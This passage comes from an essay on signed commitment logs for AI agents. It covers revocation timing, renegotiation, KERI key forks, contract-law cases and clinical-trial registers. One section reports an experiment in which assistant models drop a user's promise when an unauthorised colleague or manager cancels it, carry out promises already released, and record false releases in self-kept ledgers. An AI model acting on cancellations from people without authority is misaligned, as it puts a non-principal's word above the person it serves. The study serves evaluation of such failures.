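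The message may come from Alice, from a colleague she has named to decide for her, from another colleague, from her manager or from a bot. It may cancel outright, only hint that nobody will need the room, report that Alice has cancelled, or claim that the room is closed that day. In one version Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.

Wei and colleagues count a release as valid only if it comes from the creditor, someone the creditor has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises. If Alice is the creditor, a manager who outranks her cannot release the assistant by default, but a junior colleague can if she has named them. If the assistant hears of a release second-hand, it should ask Alice. If it is told that the action is impossible, it should check.

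The researchers combined these fifteen situations with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, a short or long wait before the condition comes true, and the presence or absence of a written policy, which gives 1,440 episodes. They used the episodes from two kinds of promise for tuning and report results on the other 1,080. The policy is a paragraph stating that only the requester or someone they name may cancel, and that the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester.

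The assistant can drop a promise on the word of someone who may not release it, or carry out a promise that the creditor or her delegate has already released. An assistant that never drops anything avoids the first error, and one that drops everything avoids the second, so the researchers measured both. In this table, each cell gives the percentage of runs without the policy and then with it:

| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise on the wrong person's word | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Handled the episode correctly |
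|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 | 8 / 6 | 32 / 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 | 8 / 6 | 36 / 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 | 64 / 67 | 25 / 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 | 31 / 25 | 35 / 63 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 | 36 / 28 | 29 / 49 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 | 17 / 17 | 50 / 81 |

The column for the wrong person's word shows how many times the assistant dropped a promise after a direct or hinted cancellation without asking the creditor. It includes the manager's messages only when the policy was present, because without a policy it is debatable whether a manager may cancel.

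Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly lose track of the cancellation. In the transcripts, the model acknowledges that it won't book the room, then books it a few turns later when the agenda becomes final. A policy on who may cancel does little to prevent this error.

Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol retain cancellations, but they act on a direct one from almost anyone. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague cancelled outright and 97% when the manager cancelled. For gpt-6.1-sol, the rates were 83% and 100%. With the policy, both models usually checked with the creditor first. The policy also more than halved gpt-6-luna's wrongful drops, but that model then carried out released promises more than twice as often.

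Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when the wrong person had, so some of the drops are simply forgetting. The 17% for gpt-6.1-sol comes from a flaw in the test. One kind of promise was to post an announcement, but the request left out the announcement's text, so the model asked for it and never posted.

Without the policy, five of the six models wrongly acted on the colleague's "go ahead after all" in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in only 8%. With the policy, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma still acted on it in 89% and 94% of runs. In a commitment log, such a message couldn't revive the released promise, but a careless S might sign a new one in response.

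Wei and colleagues then gave the models some of the missing information by adding a note after every message that named the open promise and its creditor. The note reduced wrongful drops in most models. But it raised the rate at which Gemma carried out released promises from 53% to 74%, because it still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled. When the researchers added a line recording the release, the rate fell to 32%. An agent that reads S's promise in a log but none of the later entries has the same incomplete information as Gemma had with the first note.

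In the last experiment, five of the models kept their own ledgers. The researchers left out gpt-6.1-sol, which never carried out a released promise. They told each model to record every promise and every change, but not who may release a promise. The ledger prevented most of the forgetting. Qwen3.5-9B carried out released promises in 6% of runs, down from 67%, and Gemma in 4%, down from 53%.

But the models also recorded releases when the person cancelling had no right to release the promise. gpt-6-luna did so in 42% of runs and Llama in 85%, with the others in between. The instructions asked for every change and gave no rule on releases, so any cancellation looked like a change to record. Once "released" was in the ledger, the model treated the promise as ended. After ordinary forgetting is subtracted, wrongful drops rose from 9% to 67% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 11% to 55% for Gemma.

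Adding the policy to the ledger cut false releases to 0% for gpt-6-luna, 1% for Qwen3.8-27B and 14% for Gemma, but only to 46% for Qwen3.5-9B and 68% for Llama. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points over the policy alone, which is within the margin of error.

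The workplace was artificial, the messages were all in English and only the creditor ever replied, so the exact rates may not carry over to real offices. The false releases are still a strong argument for requiring the creditor's signature on every release. A log that enforced this rule would have rejected all of them, including those from models that ignored the policy.

Signatures leave two problems unsolved. S can still act without reading the log. A's own agent may also be a similar model, and a colleague could persuade it to sign a release. The signature would then prove that A's agent released S, but not that anyone entitled to decide had requested it. For a valuable promise, the "who may end it" field could require a second signature from the person who ordered the machine.

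### Paying to leave

A reserved right to revoke can have a price. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) analyses contracts that set a penalty for each party. Either party may leave by paying its penalty to the other, without giving a reason.

The alternative is to list every event that would justify leaving. The parties often can't foresee them all, and the list grows quickly once combinations of events matter. Someone must also verify that an event happened, and sometimes the only party who can see it has a reason to lie. A price avoids these problems because S only has to decide whether leaving is worth the money.

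In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, with euros added, A needs a machine for a day and S can supply one. If A waits, another supplier will offer one at a price equally likely to fall anywhere between €0 and €100, so A expects to pay €50. If S waits, another customer will offer it something between €0 and €110, so S expects to earn €55. No binding contract suits both, because S wants at least €55 and A will pay at most €50.

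Now suppose they agree on €52.50, and A may leave by paying S €26.25, while S may leave by paying A €30. A's expected cost falls to €44.94 and S's expected income rises to €59.81. Each can take an unusually good outside offer, and each gets compensation if the other leaves.

Suppose B offers S €100. S pays A the €30 penalty and keeps €70, which is more than the €52.50 A had agreed to pay. If A can get another machine for €60, the penalty reduces its cost to €30, so A gains too. At this price and penalty, both sides gain whenever S's new offer is above €82.50 and A's replacement costs less than €82.50. If the replacement costs €95, A pays €65 after the penalty and would have been better off if S had stayed. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that the party left behind can lose more than the one that leaves gains. They show that both sides gain on average, judged before either knows its outside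 offer.

The penalties also give each side a reason to wait. Suppose A has found a machine for €22 and B has offered S €85. Neither A nor S knows about the other's offer, they must decide at the same moment, and both pay penalties if both leave. If S stays, A would pay €48.25 by leaving, including the penalty, and €52.50 by staying. But there is an 18% chance that S will leave, in which case A would collect €30 by staying and pay no penalty. A therefore stays, because its expected cost is €41.63 if it stays and €42.86 if it leaves.

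S stays for the same reason, since it expects €64.54 from staying and €60.38 from leaving. A then pays €52.50 although it could have had a machine for €22, and S turns down €85. Together they lose €63 that they would have gained if either had paid its penalty and left. In equilibrium, A leaves only for a price below €20.50 and S only for an offer above €90.24. If neither hoped to collect a penalty, the thresholds would be €26.25 and €82.50.

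Sandholm and Lesser favour having the parties decide in a fixed order. The second party then knows what the first has done and can compare its own offers, though the first still has a reason to hold back. Without a trusted third party to enforce the order, each side will try to go last. To prevent this, they propose that both parties send encrypted decisions and reveal the keys only after both messages have arrived. In a commitment log, each party could record a hash of its decision and then the decision itself.

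A priced exit also affects what counts as equivocation. If S promises "the machine or €30", it can make B the same promise for the same hours and keep both promises by supplying one customer and paying the other. Sandholm and Lesser count this as an advantage, since an agent can make offers to several parties at once and back out of all but one. But if, under the entry, S owes the machine until the log holds both a revocation and proof of payment, promising B the same hours before then is an equivocation.

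The entry must make clear which of these S has promised. The second form suits the Friday booking better, because the first would let S leave A waiting for the machine and pay only after Friday had passed. Under the first form, A should also check that S can afford its penalties, since an agent with no money could sell the same hours to any number of customers.

### Sent, logged or read

S signs a revocation of its offer, the log records it, and some time later A reads it. If A accepts the offer in the meantime, the outcome depends on whether the revocation takes effect when it is signed, recorded or read. Courts faced the same problem when merchants dealt by post.

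Australian Contract Law's *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* describes the leading English case on revocation, from 1880. Van Tienhoven offered goods to Byrne in a letter of 1 October and posted a revocation on 8 October. Byrne received the offer on 11 October and telegraphed its acceptance the same day. The revocation arrived on 20 October. The judge, Lindley, held that a revocation must reach the other side to be effective, so the parties had a contract from 11 October, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*.

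The acceptance took effect when Byrne sent it, but the revocation took effect only when it arrived. This rightly favours the accepting party. If revocations took effect on posting, nobody could safely act on an acceptance until any revocation already in the post could have arrived.

In *Henthorn v Fraser* (1892), Lord Herschell confined the sending rule to cases where the parties must have expected that the post might be used. Oxford University Press describes the opposite rule for telex, a near-instant system of typed messages, under which an acceptance counts on receipt. A log entry is closer to a telex than to a letter, because its author can soon check whether it arrived.

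Under Article 16 of the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), until there is a contract, a party may revoke its offer if the revocation reaches the other side before that side sends an acceptance. But an offer is irrevocable if it indicates this, for instance by fixing a time for acceptance, or if the other side reasonably relied on it as irrevocable and acted on that belief.

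English law generally lets a party revoke an offer it promised to keep open, unless the other side gave something in return for that promise. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code prevents a merchant from revoking a signed, written offer to buy or sell goods for up to three months if the offer says it will stay open, even if the other side paid nothing. Some of these rules wouldn't apply directly to S, because renting a machine isn't a sale of goods, but they differ enough that S's entry should state its own rules for revocation.

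Without such a statement, a reader may not know whether there was anything to revoke. BAILII, an online archive of judgments, summarises an 1876 Scottish case in which the seller of a horse agreed to take £150 and to let the buyer try it on a Tuesday or Wednesday. On the Monday he sold the horse to somebody else. He posted a card with the news on Tuesday, and the buyer posted an acceptance that afternoon. Both arrived on Wednesday. The court held that the seller had never made a binding offer, so he was free to sell.

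S and A could cross in the same way on Tuesday, before A's deadline at noon:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | S signs a revocation and sends it to the log |
| 10:02 | The log records the revocation |
| 10:05 | A, which last read the log at 09:55, pays the deposit and sends proof to the log |
| 10:07 | The log records the deposit |
| 10:15 | A reads the revocation |
| 10:20 | S reads about the deposit |

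Suppose for now that S may revoke without notice until A pays. If a revocation takes effect when sent, S is free at 10:00, and if it takes effect when logged, S is free at 10:02. If it takes effect when read, S is still bound, because A paid before reading it at 10:15. S is also bound under the rule in Byrne, unless a court treats the log entry as having reached A at 10:02.

Under the CISG, a notice "reaches" a business when it arrives at its address, even if nobody has opened it. A message in A's inbox at 10:03 would therefore free S, but an entry that A has to look for might not.

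From 10:05 to 10:15, A believes it has a machine and S believes it is free. This is the misalignment described earlier. Chopra and Singh's *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (2009) warns that even well-behaved agents can become misaligned because they see messages in different orders. Their *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (2015) says that shortcomings in their earlier method limited its practical use. King and colleagues later extended the work to commitments with deadlines.

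King and colleagues deliberately define alignment as one-sided. Whenever the creditor concludes from the messages it has seen that a commitment is active, the debtor must conclude the same, but the debtor may think a commitment is active when the creditor doesn't. If A has released S and S hasn't noticed, S keeps the machine free longer than it needs to and may lose a booking, but A isn't harmed. If S has revoked and A hasn't noticed, A is relying on a machine it won't get. So a release can safely take effect as soon as the log records it, but a revocation under a reserved right should take effect only after A has had time to find out.

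The time of sending is a poor basis for deciding when a revocation takes effect, because only S vouches for it and S could give a false date. The time of reading is also a poor basis, because only A knows when it read the entry, and A could delay reading to keep S bound. Both sides can check log time, but if that were the only rule, S could free itself at 10:02 without warning, and A would pay a deposit at 10:05 for a machine it had already lost.

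A notice period solves this. S-0417 requires two hours' notice, so the revocation logged at 10:02 wouldn't take effect until 12:02. S could withdraw only before A paid, and A paid before 12:02, so S is still bound. S would be bound even if A had read the revocation at 10:15 and paid at 10:30. S's right to revoke therefore only lets S make A decide within two hours, and that right is useless after 10:00 because A's noon deadline then comes first. If S wants a more certain way out, it has to reserve one in the entry, perhaps at a price.

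The notice period should be at least the longest gap between A's readings of the log plus the time A needs to respond and get an entry recorded. If A reads the log every hour and needs ten minutes to pay and log the deposit, seventy minutes is enough. When S revokes without any right to do so, the entry can take effect without notice, because A can't save the booking by paying and learning of the revocation earlier lets it start looking elsewhere.

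S must also wait for the notice to run out. If it promised the machine to B at 10:03, it would have two conflicting commitments in force while A could still pay. S could instead promise B the machine on condition that the log holds no deposit from A by noon. A could name the last checkpoint it had read in its deposit entry. S would then know that A paid without having seen the revocation.

A may also hear of a revocation from somebody other than S. Legalfly's *Case summary Dickinson v Dodds* explains that in this 1876 English case, a buyer could no longer accept an offer once he knew that the seller had sold to someone else, even though he heard the news from a third person. For agents, this rule would let a rumour count as a revocation. A log makes the rule unnecessary, because A can check it for S's signed entry.

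### When readers do not check

A revocation in the log protects only agents that read it. Web certificates have long had the same problem. If a thief steals a site's key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but a browser that never receives the revocation will still accept the thief's site as genuine.

A browser could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the issuer about a single certificate instead of downloading a list of revoked ones. A worse flaw than the loss of privacy that Coclin described was that browsers generally accepted the certificate if no answer came, since otherwise a fault at the issuer would have made thousands of sites unreachable. An attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection can usually block the question too, so the check tended to fail when the visitor needed it.

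The web is now abandoning this approach. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. The same year, Firefox brought CRLite to all its desktop users. With CRLite, the browser regularly downloads a heavily compressed set of revoked certificates and checks it on the user's computer. The check therefore doesn't reveal which sites the user visits, and it sends no request at the time of the visit that an attacker could block.

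The compression relies on filters, which store a rough fingerprint of each revoked certificate and so sometimes flag a valid one by mistake. In CRLite's original design, the builder tests the filter against every certificate in the public Certificate Transparency logs and puts the wrongly flagged ones in a second, smaller filter. That filter can also produce false matches, so the builder keeps adding filters until no errors remain. The method works because the logs list all the certificates a browser should encounter.

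A commitment log contains every promise an agent could ask about, so the operator could publish a compressed set of ended promises with each checkpoint. Agents could check a promise against this set without reading the whole log. Anyone with a full copy of the log could rebuild the set and show whether the operator had left out a revocation.

The set would still be only as current as the last download. A set that A fetched at 09:55 wouldn't include the 10:02 revocation, so the notice period also has to cover the time between downloads.

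Agents also need a rule for when they can't get a fresh set. The safe assumption depends on who is about to act, whereas browsers simply assumed that nothing had been revoked. Before A pays a deposit or turns down another machine, it should allow for the possibility that S has revoked its promise. S should assume that its promise to A still stands when deciding whether to promise the machine to B.

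## Renegotiation and replacement: changing a promise by agreement

Often both sides want to keep a promise but change its terms. Suppose on Wednesday S learns that a technician can service the machine only on Friday, and A would be just as happy to use the machine on Saturday. A could release S and then ask for a new promise, but if S refused to sign for Saturday, A would be left with no promise. If S signed for Saturday first, it would owe A both days until A released it from Friday. A renegotiation avoids both problems by ending the old version and starting the new one in a single step.

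### The amendment procedure

One side writes a new version of the promise that names the old version by its hash. It signs this proposal and logs it with a deadline for the answer. The other side logs a signed acceptance that contains the hash of the proposal. Only then does the old version end. For S-0417, the log would look like this:

| Log time | Entry | What S owes A from then on |
|---|---|---|
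| Monday 09:00 | Version 1, signed by S | Friday, if A pays the deposit |
| Tuesday 10:30 | A's deposit | Friday |
| Wednesday 10:00 | S's proposal of version 2, which replaces version 1: Saturday 17 October, 09:00 to 17:00; open until 16:00 | Friday, or Saturday instead if A accepts |
| Wednesday 11:30 | A's acceptance of version 2 | Saturday only |

Version 2 should state every term, including the ones that stay the same. S can't copy the deposit condition unchanged, because version 2 would then require a payment before a deadline that passed on Tuesday. Version 2 should instead say that A's existing deposit counts. S may also have promised to refund the deposit if it fails to deliver. That promise would need an update too, because it refers to Friday.

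Checks by outsiders can go out of date in the same way. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes a compliance service that approves a supplier's offer. The supplier then revises the offer and the buyer accepts the revision, so every step succeeds even though nobody has checked the accepted terms. In the paper's design, Talea, each check and acceptance names the exact version it covers. Amendments need a newly confirmed version, but the safety proofs don't cover amendments, and the commercial part of Talea exists only as a specification.

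From 10:00 to 11:30 on Wednesday, S still owes A the machine on Friday. If S promises Friday to B at 10:45, it equivocates for forty-five minutes, even though A's acceptance at 11:30 ends the conflict. S can't safely promise Saturday to anyone else either, because A may still accept. One booking therefore ties up two days, which gives S a reason to set a short deadline for A's reply. S could also promise Friday to B on condition that A's acceptance is in the log by 16:00.

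If A had proposed the move, S would have had to keep only Friday free. A would have offered to give up Friday in exchange for Saturday, but S would have promised nothing about Saturday, so it could have rented that day to B and turned A down.

Silence is harder to interpret when the parties have no shared log. In one of Eberhardt and Habiba's examples, an airline accepts a hotel's offer of 120 rooms at 600 dirhams and sets aside 72,000 dirhams. The deadline for the hotel's confirmation passes without an answer. The hotel may have confirmed in time and the message may be late, so an airline that frees the money could spend it twice. This failure appeared in a small model of the protocol when the researchers let the buyer free its funds at the deadline. Talea's buyer therefore waits for a confirmation or a refusal. S doesn't have to wait for an answer after the deadline, because log time determines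 whether an acceptance was in time. If the log recorded no acceptance before 16:00, version 1 stands and Saturday is free.

### Two successors to the same version

Proposals can cross. Suppose that at 10:00 S proposes Saturday, and a minute later A, which hasn't read the proposal, asks to keep Friday but run from 11:00 to 19:00. The log records that A accepted Saturday at 10:10 and S accepted the later Friday slot at 10:30. Version 1 now has two successors, each signed by both parties.

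If S promised Friday to B at 10:20, whether it equivocated depends on which successor counts. S was free to make that promise if the Saturday version counts, but it promised the same hours twice if the other one does. S could show each customer whichever version suits S. Two successors to one version are therefore evidence of equivocation, unless the log already had a published rule for which one prevails.

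The simplest rule is that the first successor with both signatures in the log prevails. Version 1 ended at 10:10, so S's acceptance at 10:30 of a proposal to replace it has no effect. If both sides still prefer the later Friday slot, they can propose it as version 3, but S would first have to settle with B. Favouring the latest successor would also produce a single answer, but it would let S and A take Friday back after B had relied on the log.

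The same rule applies when a proposer changes its mind. If S logs a second proposal while A's acceptance of the first is on its way, the acceptance still counts because it names the first proposal by hash. Under a similar rule in Talea, a newer offer can't cancel an acceptance already in transit.

### How KERI settles forks

Identity systems have the same problem with keys, and Trust over IP's *KERI specification* sets out detailed rules for it. In the KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure) protocol, the controller of an identifier keeps a signed log of the identifier's keys. An inception event creates the identifier and lists its first keys, and a rotation event replaces the current keys. An interaction event leaves the keys unchanged and can record the hash of outside data, such as a promise.

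Each event has a sequence number, and every event after the first contains the hash of the previous one. Inception and rotation events also contain hashes of the next keys, which the controller keeps in reserve. Someone who steals only the current signing key can sign interactions but can't rotate the keys.

Readers follow the rule "first seen, always seen, never unseen", which means that once a reader's software has accepted an event at a position, it never discards that event. KERI calls it duplicity when a different but validly signed event exists for the same position. A reader who finds duplicity should stop trusting the controller unless the controller can repair the log. In each copy of the log, events are also numbered in the order they were accepted, and this first-seen number can differ between copies.

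Suppose a thief uses S's signing key to add interactions at positions 3 and 4. S responds by signing a rotation for position 3 with the reserved keys. A reader that saw the thief's events first would then hold this record:

| First-seen number | Sequence number | Event | Status after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | S's inception | Undisputed |
| 1 | 1 | S's interaction | Undisputed |
| 2 | 2 | S's interaction | Undisputed |
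| 3 | 3 | Thief's interaction | Disputed |
| 4 | 4 | Thief's interaction | Disputed |
| 5 | 3 | S's rotation | Undisputed |

The rotation supersedes the thief's event at position 3 and, as a result, the event at position 4. Both stay in this reader's copy on a disputed branch, and S's next event takes position 4 on the undisputed branch.

The rules limit which events can do this. A rotation can supersede an interaction at the same position only if no other rotation comes after that interaction, so S can't replace interactions from before its last change of keys. An interaction can't supersede anything, and an ordinary rotation can't supersede another rotation. But if S holds an identifier under another's authority, such as its parent company's, it can replace that identifier's latest rotation when the parent's log shows a later approval for the new one. If the approvals themselves conflict,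 readers apply the same tests to the parent's log, and so on up the chain.

If the thief also has the reserved keys and rotates first, S's rotation arrives second and looks like the duplicitous one. S may then permanently lose an ordinary identifier. A published rule can thus lead all readers to agree on the thief's version.

Duplicity does not prove bad faith either. The web edition of Trust over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* specification describes "watchers", services that collect copies of logs for readers. If a watcher finds two fully signed and witnessed versions of an event, either somebody stole the controller's keys or the controller signed both, and the watcher may not be able to tell which.

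The analogy with promises does not extend to what counts as a conflict. If S records its promise to A at position 17 and its promise to B at position 18, KERI detects no duplicity, because each position holds one event.

KERI also lets the controller of an ordinary identifier repair its log alone. This works for keys, which belong to S, but a promise also belongs to A. If S could remove promises this way, it could falsely claim that a thief had signed Monday's booking, rotate its keys and rent the machine to B. A commitment log should let S dispute a promise by saying a thief signed it, but the promise should stay in force until A agrees or an arbitrator decides. KERI leaves the controller accountable for any harm that stolen keys cause.

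### Version rules in agent systems

Researchers have started to build agreement on changes into agents' working records. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), agents delegate tasks through commitments. Each commitment's record lists an identifier, a version number, the two agents, the outcome and the terms. Either agent may propose a revision, but it takes effect only once both agree to it. An agent that sends a message about an outdated version receives an error with the current version number. In the crossed proposals above, S's 10:30 acceptance would have returned an error showing that version 2 now applied.

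The agents keep these records locally, and the agent that delegated the task updates the status, so the records would help B no more than the ledgers described earlier.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the mechanism as a whole with teams of sixteen agents on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of 300 tasks that includes controlled failures. They split the tools among the agents so that the agents had to cooperate. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the teams scored 72.8, against 66.5 for the best of ten other methods. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, they scored 63.0 against 44.3.

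The researchers also removed parts of the mechanism one at a time. With GPT-5.4, the score fell to 56.6 without the commitment lifecycle and to 46.7 without the communication protocol. But the protocol also covers proposals, progress reports and checking results. The researchers didn't remove the rule on revisions by itself, so the results don't show whether that rule helps. A direct test would change the terms halfway through a task and compare agents that accept a change only when both sides agree with agents that follow the latest message.

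*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, uses a looser standard. It records "agreement abandonment" when an agent publicly says what it will do and then does something else without first publicly revising, retracting or renegotiating. Even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" can count as a commitment. An agent can avoid being recorded this way by announcing a change, even if its partner never accepts it. In a commitment log, such an announcement would usually be an open breach.

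### When consent is real

Two signatures prove that both sides agreed to a change, but one side may have had little choice. Suppose S tells A on Thursday evening that the machine for Friday will now cost €500 more, when it is too late for A to find another. If A signs, the change will look like an ordinary renegotiation in the log.

The classic American case on this problem is *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902). Fishermen signed on in San Francisco for a salmon season in Alaska at $50 or $60 each, plus two cents for each red salmon they helped catch. Once they reached Alaska, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company's superintendent couldn't replace them in time, so he signed a new contract. The company later refused to pay the extra money, and a federal appeals court sided with the company because the men had offered nothing in return for the raise except work they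 already owed.

This rule protects A from S's demand on Thursday. It would also allow the move to Saturday, because each side gives something up. But it can invalidate honest changes too. If S's electricity costs had tripled and A had willingly agreed to pay €50 more for the same hours, the agreement might not bind A, because S would be giving nothing new.

Under section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a change to a contract for the sale of goods can bind both sides even if only one of them gains. Section 2A-208 sets the same rule for leases of goods. Both sides must act in good faith, and according to the official comment on section 2-209, a party can't enforce a change it extorted without a legitimate commercial reason.

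Under Section 89 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a change to a contract that neither side has fully performed is binding if it is fair and equitable in view of circumstances the parties did not anticipate when they made the contract. The change can also bind to the extent that justice requires, if one side has materially changed its position in reliance on it. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island applied an early draft of this rule to a refuse collector who had asked the city of Newport for another $10,000 a year. The court upheld the increase because the city had gained about 400 homes, far more than expected.

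A log can preserve evidence that helps readers judge whether a reason is good. A proposal should state its reason and what each side would give up, and its log time shows how close to the deadline it came. If S blames a fault in the machine, readers can check whether it reported the fault before it asked for money. A should also be able to log a protest after Friday, because S might refuse to hand over the machine if A protested beforehand. Readers should treat the new version as in force until someone with authority sets the change aside.

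The log's signature rule may also differ from the law. A log that accepts only signed and recorded amendments works like a contract clause that rules out oral changes. The UK Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018). Section 2-209 also recognises these clauses, but under it a failed attempt to change the contract can operate as a waiver. If A tells S by phone that Saturday is fine, S may have a defence in court even though the log still shows the promise as due on Friday.

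### Changes that third parties cannot see

Outsiders may also rely on a promise. Suppose C analyses A's results and has booked staff for Friday evening because the log shows that A will have the machine that day. If S and A privately agree to move the date to Saturday, both are satisfied, but C pays its staff to wait.

Economists have studied this problem mostly through promises meant to influence a rival. Suppose S promises A that it will run a second machine for A if another provider, T, enters the market. Running it would cost S €100 and be worth €40 to A. The extra capacity would push prices down, so T stays out if it believes the promise. But if T enters, S can pay A €70 to cancel, which leaves each of them €30 better off than if S had kept the promise. T can foresee this, so the promise may not deter it.

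Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether people who hire an agent to act for them, for example in dealings with a competitor, can make a credible commitment through a contract that outsiders can't observe. His answer is no when everyone knows that some contract could solve the usual problems of hiring an agent, and when principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. Terms included only to motivate the agent or share risk may then also commit the agent credibly.

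Publishing the original contract doesn't fully solve the problem if the parties can secretly change it. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) analysed publicly announced contracts that the parties can always renegotiate privately. Whether the announcement still commits anyone depends on how each side's best action changes with the other's, and on how the rival's actions affect the people who hired the agents. Dewatripont's earlier *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) showed that private information can preserve some commitment. In the example, if S doesn't know what the second machine is worth to A, the two may fail to agree on a price for cancelling.

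With a public log, C can learn at 11:30 on Wednesday about the move to Saturday, in time to rebook its staff. The log helps less with T. T can check before entering that S's promise still stands, but S and A would gain just as much by cancelling it openly after T had entered. To make the promise more credible, S and A would have to limit their freedom to change it, for example with a long notice period for amendments.

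S and A can also avoid the log altogether. If they agree privately to skip Friday, S doesn't deliver and A doesn't complain. The log could require A to confirm that it received the machine, so that C can tell from a missing confirmation that something has changed. But A could still sign a false confirmation.

### What publicity costs

A public amendment can reveal a party's bargaining position. In Eberhardt and Habiba's main example, an airline needs 300 rooms after a disruption and has 200,000 dirhams to spend. The first hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 dirhams each, the second offers 100 at 580, and the third offers 80 at 650. The airline asks the first hotel for a price of 560 because of the second hotel's offer. If the third hotel learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short, it would have reason to raise its price.

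Each hotel may therefore see only its own deal. Eberhardt and Habiba conclude that when counterparties compete, a shared record becomes a set of two-party channels, and only the airline can see them all. A hotel then can't tell whether the airline has promised the same money to someone else. The researchers limit this conclusion to competitors, since companies that cooperate on one deal may agree to share its record.

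Partial disclosure could work for S's machine. B needs to know which hours S has promised and which version is in force, but not what A pays. The log could contain the machine, the hours and the status, with only a hash of the price. S and A would keep the price itself and could reveal it in a dispute. B could still learn how busy S is, and if S had only a few regular customers, B might guess who had booked.

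Publicity also makes small favours more trouble to arrange. S and A might agree by message to start twenty minutes late, but formally changing the entry takes a proposal, two signatures and a permanent record. The original entry could instead allow minor changes within set limits, such as a start up to thirty minutes late if A asks, with only one short notice needed.

### Clinical trial registers as a test

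Medicine has used a public register of plans for years. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers must register its outcomes, the measurements by which they will judge the treatment. Otherwise they could measure many things and report only the ones that came out well. The CONSORT reporting guidelines allow later changes, but researchers must declare and explain them in the published paper.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested how well this works. They took every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, 67 in all. They compared each report with the trial's protocol, or with its registry entry if they could find no protocol from before the start. If somebody had since edited the registry entry, they used its archived history to find the earlier version. They counted a change that the paper declared as correct reporting.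 They sent the journal a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with an undeclared discrepancy:

| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes reported correctly | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
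| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

Reporting was worse for secondary outcomes, of which the papers reported 55% correctly. The papers also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial, and declared only about 14% of new outcomes. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter, while *Annals* and the *BMJ* put the letters online immediately. The *BMJ* also formally corrected one trial.

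The journals disputed the standard and the method. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison took the researchers one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said that errors in registry entries were a matter for the registries' overseers, and that the letters gave too little detail. The *Annals* editors argued that registry entries are often outdated or vague and that no trial is perfectly designed at the outset. Goldacre and colleagues answered that CONSORT allows changes if the paper declares them. They also pointed out that none of the five *Annals* trials had a protocol that was public before the trial began.

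Twenty teams of trial authors replied to the published letters, and Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies in a companion paper. One team said it had settled its analysis plan before anyone unblinded the data. Researchers who haven't seen the results can't choose outcomes to suit them, but readers can weigh this defence only if the paper mentions the change. Another team said it would report its missing cost outcomes in a later paper. A third objected to counting each date of measurement as a separate outcome. That convention gave its trial 21 undeclared additions, so the count of 365 depends partly on it.

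Goldacre and colleagues were a party to these disputes and chose which replies to quote, so their labels for the replies, such as "rhetoric", should be read with some caution. But they published their coding for every trial, and they know of only two errors among 756 discrepancies. Their study shows that determined readers can use a public register to find unannounced changes, and that people may leave many changes unannounced even when anyone can check. It has no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show how many changes registration prevented.

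One trial had three different sets of outcomes, recorded at about the same time in two registries and a protocol. In a commitment log, this would be a fork with no rule for choosing between the versions. Software could find such cases quickly if each version included a reference to the one it replaced and had its terms in fixed fields.

A creditor also has more reason to check than most readers of a medical journal, because it stands to lose the machine. But it needs somewhere to report what it finds. COMPare had to ask the journals that had published the faulty reports to print corrections. A commitment log should accept A's signed notice of an unannounced change even if S does not consent, and the operator should not be able to refuse the notice because of its content.

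## Establishing which promise came first

Whether S revised its promise to A openly or equivocated often depends on whether A's release came before S's promise to B. This order is easy to check within one log. If readers have compared checkpoints and found no split view, the log recorded entry 40 before entry 41, whatever any clock showed. An entry's receipt gives its position. In a sample receipt from Birkholz and colleagues, the log has eight entries, numbered from zero, so the entry at index 7 is the last. The operator may issue a new receipt for the same entry later, so a receipt's age doesn't show when the entry was recorded.

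But position shows only the order of recording. The agents may have made or received their promises in a different order, as in these two possible histories of a Wednesday morning:

| Event | Early promise | Late release |
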